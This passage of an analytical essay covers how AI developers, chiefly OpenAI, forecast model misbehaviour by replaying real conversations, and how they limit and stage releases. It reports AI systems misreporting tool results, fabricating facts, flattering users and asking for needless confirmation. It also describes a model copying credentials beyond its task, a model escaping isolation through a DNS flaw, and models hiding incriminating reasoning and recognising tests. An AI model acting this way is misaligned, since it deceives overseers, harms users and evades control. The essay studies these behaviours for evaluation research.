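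Even when the distance is close to zero, the tests could have gaps that undermine an absence claim. At a distance of 0.02, for example, they could entirely omit a kind of job that makes up 2% of real use.

A test set can cover every kind of job and still miss the failure region. Suppose the developer assembles 500 spreadsheet jobs, 300 email jobs and 200 shared-folder jobs, exactly the customers' mix, and none of them includes a stray password. The distance by type of job is zero, but the test set's severity against the password fault is also zero. In the 29 planted-password tests, every job has a locked folder with a password within reach, compared with 5% of customers' jobs. The distance on that feature is 0.95, and the severity is about 95%.

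The developer can connect the two by labeling each real job and each test by whether the suspected cause is present, for example whether the agent could find a password it wasn't meant to use. If such passwords do trigger the fault, the share of tests where the agent could find one is f in the severity formula. A list of job types won't suggest this label, so the developer has to get it from a failure someone has already seen or from a guess about how the agent might go wrong.

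## Replaying real conversations to predict behaviour before release

Records of real use can also serve as tests, which avoids having to guess in advance which features matter. In a method called *deployment simulation*, OpenAI takes conversations that people had with an older model, cuts each one off after one of the user's messages, and has a new model write the next reply. The researchers count how often the new model misbehaves in these replies to forecast how often it will do so after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tests the method on the GPT-5 series, which OpenAI released from August 2025 onwards.

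The method tests a model on ordinary requests in their usual proportions, which hand-written tests rarely do. It also produces a predicted rate of a behaviour, which the developer can compare with the real rate a few weeks later.

### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest. The part they keep is the *prefix*.
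2. The new model writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment built to resemble the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The researchers add any new kind to their list, fix the grading instructions for every kind, and measure how often each occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, they apply the same grading instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

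In the paper's notation, r(X → Y) is the rate of a given misbehaviour when model X answers conversations recorded with model Y, and r(X) is the rate when people use X. OpenAI forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour from conversations with GPT-5.2, so each forecast is a value of r(5.4 → 5.2) and is accurate if it matches r(5.4).

Suppose the supplier agent is replacing an older agent, and the developer replays 1,000 of the older agent's jobs. As in the earlier calculation, about 50 of them will have a stray password within reach, which gives a severity of about 0.99 against that fault. Nobody has to think of testing for passwords beforehand. But the replay has to recreate the file containing the password and make the login work, and a grader or the audit has to detect the login.

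### The conversations and the faults

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations, roughly 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. All were with the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer.

OpenAI tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate, help with violent crime, and replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine mostly concern deception, such as stating something that the model's own reasoning marks as untrue, misreporting what a tool returned, or promising to keep working in the background when it can't. GPT-5 Thinking graded only the last reply in each conversation. For these nine kinds, it also read the model's reasoning.

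The conversations come only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excludes Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, requests through the API (the interface that other companies' software uses), sessions with the coding agent Codex, and every conversation with an attached file. The rates therefore describe ordinary chat. A developer whose agent reads invoices for business customers would find almost nothing in the sample that resembles the agent's work.

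The researchers registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026. After the model's release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day. The researchers therefore made the GPT-5.4 forecasts in the main analysis after release, but without knowing the real rates. They reconstructed the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact.

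### Which way each fault would move

OpenAI compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One uses its Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI already uses this set in launch decisions. The other method assumes that a new model will misbehave as often as the previous one.

The Challenging Prompts cover nine of the 20 faults, which gives 27 comparisons over three changes of model. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these large changes (92%), and the Challenging Prompts predicted 7 (54%). Across all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right in 20 and the Challenging Prompts in 16. When all 20 faults are included, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often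 AI models will fail* gives the 92% figure without mentioning that it leaves out 11 of the 20 faults.

Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses come from extremism. No model failed any of those prompts, so the test predicted no change, but the real rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. Without extremism, the simulation would score 9 out of 10 and the Challenging Prompts 7 out of 10, which is a much smaller gap and rests on very few cases.

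Results on hard prompts can also predict a change in the wrong direction. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, failures on the Challenging Prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the failure rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. The simulation correctly predicted a fall. For sexual content from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, both methods predicted a fall, but the rate in real use rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

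### How close the rates were

This table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results, in incidents per 100,000 replies:

| Fault | GPT-5.2, real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
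| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method was most accurate for misreporting tools, which became three times as common. The simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. It was least accurate for calculator hacking, in which the model uses web search as a calculator, a behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted a fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the real rate tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low. The paper acknowledges that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

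OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared forecast and real rates for 60 pairs of a fault and a release. It found a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale and a median error of a factor of 1.5. Both figures are less impressive than they sound. Some faults are a hundred times as common as others, so any method that separates common faults from rare ones will produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the paper's figures for each fault give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

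The registered statistical test led to the same conclusion. It scores a forecast by how unlikely the observed count was under that forecast, and the simulation did not beat the previous model's rates on average (p = 0.66). The simulation's forecast was closer for 11 of the 20 faults. The average depends heavily on fabricated facts, whose rate the simulation predicted would halve but which rose by a fifth. Without that fault, the simulation would have scored better on average.

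The researchers point out that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 for many faults, which makes the old rate a hard forecast to beat. The simulation came closer to the actual rate than the old rate did for eight of the 11 faults whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the other nine. The result on the 11 is valuable because large changes matter most to a release decision. But a developer learns which rates changed only after release, and choosing those faults guarantees that the old rate is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5. A forecast also has to avoid false alarms and false comfort about stable faults, and the simulation did badly at that.

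The simulation's rates were closer than those from the Challenging Prompts for six of nine faults (p = 0.047). The paper warns that this result isn't confirmatory, because the researchers had corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes. They also corrected a GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts that had been mistyped as 74 instead of 267.7, an error that had made their own method look better. The forecasts registered in March did not beat either simpler method by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.64 and 0.13). The difference between the March and April forecasts shows how much the results depend on the details of the simulation.

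### Changed inputs and imperfect surroundings

A forecast can be wrong because people's requests changed between the two models, or because the simulated environment differed from the real product. The researchers separated these causes by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which uses the right requests in the simulated environment. The ratio of the forecast to the real rate then splits into two parts:

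r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first bracket measures the effect of the changed requests, and the second that of the imperfect environment. These effects can cancel. For example, the forecast looks perfect if the changed requests double it and the environment halves it.

The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Changed requests therefore account for at most a factor of 2.5 in the calculator hacking error, and the environment for at least a factor of eight. But both rates used to estimate the effect of changed requests come from the simulated environment. If that environment almost never triggers a fault, comparing them can't show how changed requests would have affected the fault's rate in real use.

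The researchers suspect that the main cause was the software they used to generate the replies, which differed from the software used for live ChatGPT. They have since changed this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) repeats the check on GPT-5.5. The median error from the environment is 1.2 for disallowed content, and these errors are mostly consistent with chance. For misaligned behaviour the median is 1.5, and several of the errors are too large to be due to chance.

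The real rates of faults also drift while a model is in use. For the typical fault, the rate varied more within one model's release period than between one model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's standing instructions during these periods, which makes the pattern hard to interpret. The researchers tentatively conclude that forecasts should use the most recent conversations rather than the long history they used.

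### Whether a model notices the replay

The paper also tested whether replayed conversations look like tests. It used records of GPT-5.2 in real conversations, in replays of its own conversations (5.2 → 5.2), and in traditional tests, which included exam questions, coding tasks and scenarios designed to tempt a model into scheming. Separate GPT-5.2 calls read each record and judged whether it came from an evaluation. Other monitors looked for *metagaming*, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario's story, and for reasoning about being tested for alignment.

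| Measure | Traditional tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Judged to be an evaluation | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions being tested for alignment | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The judge classified 5.1% of the replays as evaluations, and the replays were within a factor of 2.6 of real use on all three measures.

Much of the gap comes from obvious features of the traditional tests. The judge's reasoning mostly cited exam-style questions or requests to produce a file called "solution.py". Replayed user messages don't have these features. Neither do tests built from hard real conversations, and OpenAI notes that many of its traditional tests come from real traffic and avoid the problem. Replay's advantage in realism is therefore over invented scenarios.

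Unlike in this experiment, in a replay before a real release the new model continues a conversation in which its predecessor wrote the earlier replies, and it might notice the change of style. One of the 20 tracked faults, mentioning being in an evaluation, provides a partial check. GPT-5.4 did this in 2.7 out of 100,000 replies when it continued GPT-5.2's conversations, compared with 2.2 in real use. That is reassuring, but only about mentions, and similar averages don't rule out deployment awareness in a few high-stakes cases.

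### Simulating what tools return

A chat replay needs only text, but an agent's next step depends on what its tools return. Restoring every file and service as it was is often impractical. If an unreleased model acted on live systems instead, the test could cause the harm it was meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model read each tool call and write the response that the tool would probably have given. That simulator has four aids:

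- **The original session.** An identical call gets the recorded answer, and a similar call gets a plausible variation of it. This also reproduces outages and failed connections, which often provoke misbehaviour.
- **A copy of the code from that time.** The simulator can run commands in it when they need no outside connection.
- **A searchable collection of past tool calls and responses.** It shows the simulator what a particular tool's output normally looks like.
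- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a request would have returned.

The researchers tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff used Codex. A judge model, GPT-5.4, saw the same opening with two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, where 50% means it couldn't tell the difference. The 11.6% shows that the judge could detect a poor simulation, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the 49.5%. But the researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, while also improving the judge. When OpenAI repeated the test for GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model in July 2026, with that model as the judge, it picked the simulated ending 42% of the time.

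Realistic text doesn't guarantee that the simulated environment contains the same opportunities to misbehave. If the old agent never opened a folder, its simulated contents may be a guess, as in the workspaces that Shi and colleagues rebuilt. The sample included only sessions for which OpenAI had the complete code. A shared drive, email account or payment system may be much harder to restore than code.

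A more direct check is whether the simulation reproduces known rates of misbehaviour. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own internal coding sessions, its misbehaviour rates were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. This is evidence that the simulation is realistic for common faults in OpenAI's own coding work. In the more recent *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can still reveal that a task is artificial and change the model's behaviour, and it expects models to get better at detecting them.

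### Forecasts from public conversations

OpenAI also tested whether outside researchers could use WildChat in place of ChatGPT's private logs. It replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations for each of three models and compared the resulting rates of behaviour with those in deployment. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

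Sheahan and Carroll extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 faults. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% were within a factor of 11. They were accurate enough to distinguish rare faults from common ones, but not to tell whether a fault occurs in 5 or 50 replies out of 100,000. Replaying WildChat conversations also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about its real rate. Those conversations are older than any model with the fault, so old prompts can expose a new fault if it appears in ordinary requests.

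The forecasts were much worse for the six faults most closely connected to agent work, which include calculator hacking, misreporting tools and claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report that the raw errors for these faults were about 37 times larger than for the others. They also give an average error of 3.6 for all eight misalignment faults, which include these six. The two figures are consistent only if the averages were calculated differently, presumably because a few enormous errors dominate the first. The forecasts were probably worse for the six faults because WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools. The real rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT, so the study doesn't show how inaccurate forecasts from WildChat would be for a dedicated agent such as Codex.

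Outsiders also can't usually see a model's private reasoning. When the graders lost access to it, the average error for the misalignment faults rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a grader can hardly tell that a model is hiding doubts without seeing those doubts in its reasoning.

### What OpenAI has done with the method since

OpenAI has continued to use the method, and it next published forecasts of GPT-5.5's rates in that model's system card. It then changed the simulation so much that it could no longer compare those forecasts fairly with the real rates. OpenAI says it will prioritise such comparisons in future. For now, the GPT-5.4 study remains the only full comparison of blind forecasts with real rates.

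For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared one simulation with another so that any flaw in the simulated environment would affect both. OpenAI predicted that the model would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and poor responses on mental health falling from 0.03% to 0.02%. It used a 10% significance threshold without correcting for the number of categories tested. With about ten categories, chance alone would produce about one apparent change.

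The simulation of internal coding sessions was more useful. It predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would do things a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored its staff's real use, it found increases of similar size. In one real case, a user asked the model only to keep a job running. When the job couldn't read its cloud files, the model searched hidden stores of credentials and copied access tokens to another machine. This is very close to the stray-password fault, and the successful prediction is some evidence that replay can anticipate a rise in faults of this kind.

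OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks with Astra, the company's flagship model from September. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The grader identifies misbehaviour partly from a model's written reasoning, and the card also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information there, so some of the reduction could reflect better-hidden misbehaviour. Other evidence supports a real improvement. For example, in tests with barriers such as denied access, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI calls the replay result an additional signal about risk inside the company, not a direct measure of safety for outside customers.

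### How severe a test it is

A pass rate on a set of hard prompts is difficult to contradict, because it doesn't predict what users will see. A forecast of 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies can be checked against real use, and 700,000 real conversations were easily enough to refute it. The comparison after release is therefore a severe test of the forecast, and it also shows which forecasts to distrust.

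Comparing the forecast with the real rate doesn't test the graders, because the same graders produce both. If a grader misses half of a model's lies, it halves both rates, and the forecast looks just as accurate. False alarms matter most for rare faults. Suppose a fault occurs in 5 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader catches all of them but also wrongly flags 10 of every 100,000 good replies. Two-thirds of its flags are false, before and after release, so the two rates can agree closely even though most of the flagged replies are good. People would have to check a sample of both flagged and unflagged replies to find these errors. OpenAI reused graders it had already validated for its system cards, but acknowledges that their labels may be imprecise for rare faults.

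Even with perfect graders, the method can miss rare faults. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A service with a million requests a day could therefore have a fault that occurs almost five times a day but is too rare for the method to measure.

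The search for unknown faults has a higher threshold. The researchers assumed that their audit would find any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample. A fault at a rate of 2.9 per 100,000 would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With ten such faults, the chance of missing any of them is at most 5%. When the researchers audited GPT-5.4's real conversations, they found no new kind. But the 5% limit holds only if the audit catches everything that appears at least ten times, and the evidence for that is one past success with calculator hacking, which was common in GPT-5.1. To measure the audit's sensitivity, OpenAI would have to plant faults of several kinds at several rates and count how many it finds.

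The paper suggests sampling more of the conversations where misbehaviour seems likely, then correcting for their extra weight. This would catch rarer faults if the old conversations contain the situations that trigger them. They can't contain situations that a new tool creates, such as the supplier agent's first payments, or the harder jobs that people may bring to a more capable model.

It isn't clear whether replay would have caught the faults of the long-running model that OpenAI paused access to in 2026. In a replay, such a model could keep trying where an older one gave up, but the simulator would then have to generate a response to each new attempt without a recorded one to copy.

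The strongest evidence for the method comes from OpenAI, which invented it and tested it on conversations that only OpenAI can read. The company chose the sample, wrote the graders, measured the outcomes and published only totals. It also disclosed its mistakes, including some that favoured its own method, and reported that the simulation failed to beat the simplest alternative. No independent replication appears to have been published by early October 2026. Another AI company could repeat the study on its own traffic. Outside researchers can make forecasts from WildChat but can't check them, because only the developer knows the real rates.

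## Fitting the safety claim to the conditions tested

Replaying conversations, rebuilding workspaces and staging long jobs all bring the tests closer to real use. A developer can also narrow the gap by claiming less about the agent or letting it do less. If the supplier agent has passed tests only on half-hour jobs with ten tools, the developer can tell customers that, or limit the released agent to half-hour jobs and those ten tools.

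### Tying a claim to the level of its evidence

Vishwarupe and colleagues, whose audit found no benchmark that measures help with checking results, want every claim about alignment (whether a system behaves as people intend) to state the level of its evidence. They distinguish four levels:

- model: what training built in, such as a tendency to decline fraud
- response: what the model writes for fixed inputs, as in the 1,000 refusals
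- interaction: how it behaves over a conversation, for example whether it asks which invoices a customer means
- deployment: how the whole system behaves inside a company's workflow, with its rules and supervisors

They write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is everything built around it (instructions, memory, tools, interface), and C is the context (users, tasks, oversight). A test of M alone can't determine B unless S and C are fixed or make no difference. Suppose two medical services use the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and shows its first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before answering. Tests of the model alone give both services the same score. Santos-Grueiro's theorem has a similar form, but here the model needs no hidden disposition, because the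 difference in behaviour comes from the software around it.

Their 180 transcripts, in which instructions to support checking helped Claude Opus 4.7 but not GPT-4o, show that S matters in practice. The experiment also included a third model and three other sets of instructions. One was an ordinary chatbot's, one told the model to clear up ambiguities before answering, and one told it to propose a plan and wait for approval. Twelve of the 15 prompts, on medicine, law and technology, left out information that mattered. This table gives the average scores on those twelve for helping the user check the result, from 0 to 2:

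| Model | Plain | Clarify first | Plan and confirm | Support checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Llama scored far higher than the other two models with plain instructions, but when the instructions were to support checking, its score fell by more than half and Claude was far ahead. A developer who picked a model from the plain test and then added those instructions would have picked the wrong one. The coders didn't know which instructions had produced each transcript, so they couldn't have favoured the expected result. But Llama's differences could be due to chance (p = 0.063), and the study tried only one version of each set of instructions.

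Vishwarupe and colleagues also propose that evidence at one level is enough for a claim at that level but gives only an upper bound for claims at higher levels. Their own experiment contradicts the upper bound. They treat the plain chatbot as the response-level baseline, and Claude scored above its baseline of 0.42 when given better instructions. Software around a model can also block a bad action that the model would have taken. A low-level result therefore doesn't show whether the result at a higher level will be better or worse.

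To put the proposal into practice, they offer a six-row reporting template that accepts "not measured" as an entry. Its last row replaces "this model is aligned" with a statement about one model on named measures in one set-up and one context. The supplier agent's entry might read "1,000 refusals of openly harmful single messages, without tools; jobs with live files not measured." Yu and colleagues similarly ask the makers of safety benchmarks to list the risks they leave out and their assumptions about deployment.

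Vishwarupe and colleagues answer the usual objection, that results tied to one set-up can't be compared across companies, by suggesting that laboratories agree on standard sets of instructions and test every model under each. This would multiply the work but keep results comparable. They accept that the template certifies nothing. A developer can write "not measured" in every row and still advertise a safe agent, and Vishwarupe and colleagues count on reviewers to notice. The template doesn't make the agent fail less often, so it doesn't protect a customer who never sees it.

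### Restricting use to the tested conditions

Makers of automated vehicles restrict when and where the driving system can be used, as well as what they claim about its safety. A vehicle's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which its driving system is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. A car might drive itself only on mapped motorways, in daylight, below 60 km/h and without heavy rain. If heavy rain starts, the system has to hand control back to the driver or bring the car to a safe stop.

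The test results for the car in Srivastava's example, which include almost no snow, would be a much better guide to real use if the car refused to drive itself in snow. The unavoidable error in Srivastava's bound is proportional to the share of real use that falls in the untested region, so excluding that region from use removes the error without more testing.

For the supplier agent, the developer could set three kinds of limit:

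| Limit | How software could enforce it | What could still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of at most 30 minutes | End the session and return to the customer | Harm that builds up across sessions through saved files |
| Only the ten tested tools | Attach no others | A tool that can itself run any program |
| No deleting, and no sending outside the company | Give the agent an account without those rights | A password that opens somebody else's account |

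These limits have to be enforced in software. If the developer only writes "do not delete files" in the instructions, the limit depends on the agent following them, which is what the tests were supposed to establish.

Splitting the six-hour job into twelve half-hour runs lets the developer restate the rules before each run, and Shen and colleagues found that models rarely broke a rule they had just read. But the copied price list carries over between runs, so limiting their length would not stop the agent from sharing the folder an hour later.

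The drawbacks are considerable. The customer has to come back every half hour, and the agent can't finish a job that needs a deletion or an outside email. The developer could allow these steps with a person's approval, but experienced users of Claude Code often let it act without approving each step. Most buyers will also prefer a competitor whose agent can work through the night.

A stronger objection is that users and tools soon go outside the limits. Suppose 1,000 representative jobs inside the limits produce no failures, which puts the failure rate there below 0.3% at 95% confidence. If 2% of real jobs go outside the limits, and nothing is known about those jobs, the overall failure rate could be as high as 2.3%. If only 0.1% do, it is at most 0.4%. The strength of the claim depends mostly on the share of jobs that go outside the limits, which tests inside them can't measure.

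The way people use a model can change even when nobody lifts a limit. In 2025, OpenAI noticed that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A car can measure its speed and detect rain, but no comparable sensor reliably detects when a chat has moved from work to the user's marriage. Software can enforce limits on an agent's running time, tools and access rights, but it is much worse at enforcing limits on subject matter.

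A model may also get past its restrictions on its own. Citing the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) warns against relying on isolation alone to contain highly capable models. In September a model in training used a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the internet's address system, to get limited internet access from an isolated environment. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. When developers restrict internet access, the safety claim changes from saying that the model won't misuse the internet to saying that it can't reach it, and this new claim also needs a severe test. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to break out, which tests the barrier far more harshly than ordinary training runs do.

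### Staged release as evidence

A developer can start with tight limits and loosen them as evidence comes in. OpenAI describes three stages. Models work in isolated environments during the research stage, then employees use them for practical work, and finally the public gets access. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage.

Each stage tests conditions that the previous one could not. Employees bring real files, unclear requests and real deadlines, and IT之家 notes that they can also give a model wider internet access, the company's Slack messages and its internal systems. At this stage, OpenAI's long-running model showed the faults that led the company to pause access in 2026. But a stage provides good evidence only about the conditions that occur in it. OpenAI's employees know far more about AI than most customers and would rarely ask a model to reconcile invoices.

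No grader checks the agent's work in real use, so a fault counts as evidence only if somebody notices it. If d is the chance that a failure is noticed, the severity formula becomes 1 − (1 − frd)ⁿ. Suppose a pilot covers 5,000 ordinary jobs and the agent uses a stray password on one in 200, or about 25 times. If customers notice one such login in 50, the pilot has only a 39% chance of exposing the fault. If the developer checks the login records and catches half of them, exposure is almost certain. The severity of a pilot as a test therefore depends on how well it is monitored.

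The developer also has to be able to undo the harm. A company can restore a deleted invoice from a backup, but it can't take back a price list that a competitor has read. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can now stop a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an order to do so, but this doesn't undo an email the model has already sent. When a fault causes harm that can't be undone, finding it in real use is too late, so the evidence has to come from an earlier stage.

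A testing stage can succeed by stopping a release, as when OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal testing. OpenAI's head of safety systems told the *Wall Street Journal*, in an interview quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

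Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, accepts that staged release can work, but only if developers use each failure to find the underlying problem. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, he compares patching one symptom after another to sitting on a time bomb. Patching also weakens the evidence from later stages. If a pilot shows the agent misusing passwords in spreadsheets and the developer trains it to ignore them, a clean second pilot mostly shows that the patch works in spreadsheets. Staged release is also poor evidence about a model that behaves well until it recognises a high-stakes opportunity, because the early stages offer few such opportunities.

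### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described in detail an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that passed its checks but made the model noticeably sycophantic. After OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had mitigated the problem with new standing instructions, and the next day it started a full return to the older version.

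OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the evidence the company had before releasing the update. Its standard tests, including behavioural ones, generally looked good. A small group of users seemed to like the update in an A/B test, where some people get the new version and others the old one. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

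The standard tests were very unlikely to detect sycophancy, because none of them scored it. The A/B test was misleading, because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a model that flatters people may do better on all of these. If a sycophantic update wins such a trial 80% of the time and a sound one 60% of the time (illustrative figures), a win multiplies the odds that the update is sound by 0.75. The good result should therefore have made OpenAI slightly more worried about sycophancy. Only the expert testers' impressions suggested a problem, and OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy.

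The trial had real users and real requests, so its inputs were closer to deployment conditions than those of most safety tests. It fell short in what it measured and probably in how long it ran. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

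OpenAI had also tested many of the changes in the update separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they tipped the model towards sycophancy. One of the changes rewarded the model in training for thumbs-up ratings, so the release trial relied partly on the same signal that had helped to cause the sycophancy.

According to the same statement, the problem became clear within about two days of the full release, in a product that 500 million people used each week. Sycophancy was easy to notice, and OpenAI could restore the old model in about 24 hours, but it could not undo whatever users had done on the model's advice. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good, adding tests for sycophancy, and in some cases running an earlier trial with volunteers.

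### How developers and official bodies state the limit

Some definitions of a safety case already tie safety to the conditions of use. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use, and industries such as aviation and nuclear power rely on them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as an argument about deployment "in a given context". The UK's AI Security Institute, under its earlier name, asked for a case that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment", and Anthropic adopted that wording for its own safety case sketches. Under either definition, a case for the supplier agent no longer holds once the developer adds the payment tool.

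The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by independent experts backed by more than 30 governments, warns that results from pre-release tests don't reliably predict a model's risks in real use. The report assesses the field and does not certify any model, so it makes no safety claim of its own that would need limiting to the conditions tested.

OpenAI conceded in July 2026 that test conditions "will never perfectly match" those of actual use. That applies equally to tests that resemble real work and tests that don't, so it doesn't help a customer decide which results to distrust. The system card for GPT-6 Astra is more specific. It uses the replay of internal coding tasks as evidence only about risk inside the company, which limits the conclusion to the conditions tested.

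OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Its guidelines include worst-case stress tests, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI also asks developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, not use by staff or the public. This restricts where the guidelines apply, but it does not limit what a passed test shows.

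Mowshowitz thinks that even the full list would not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he distrusts listing risks one by one. He also wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model abandons it. By that rule, the supplier agent's failed login would be an incident, and a pilot could expose the fault before any password worked.
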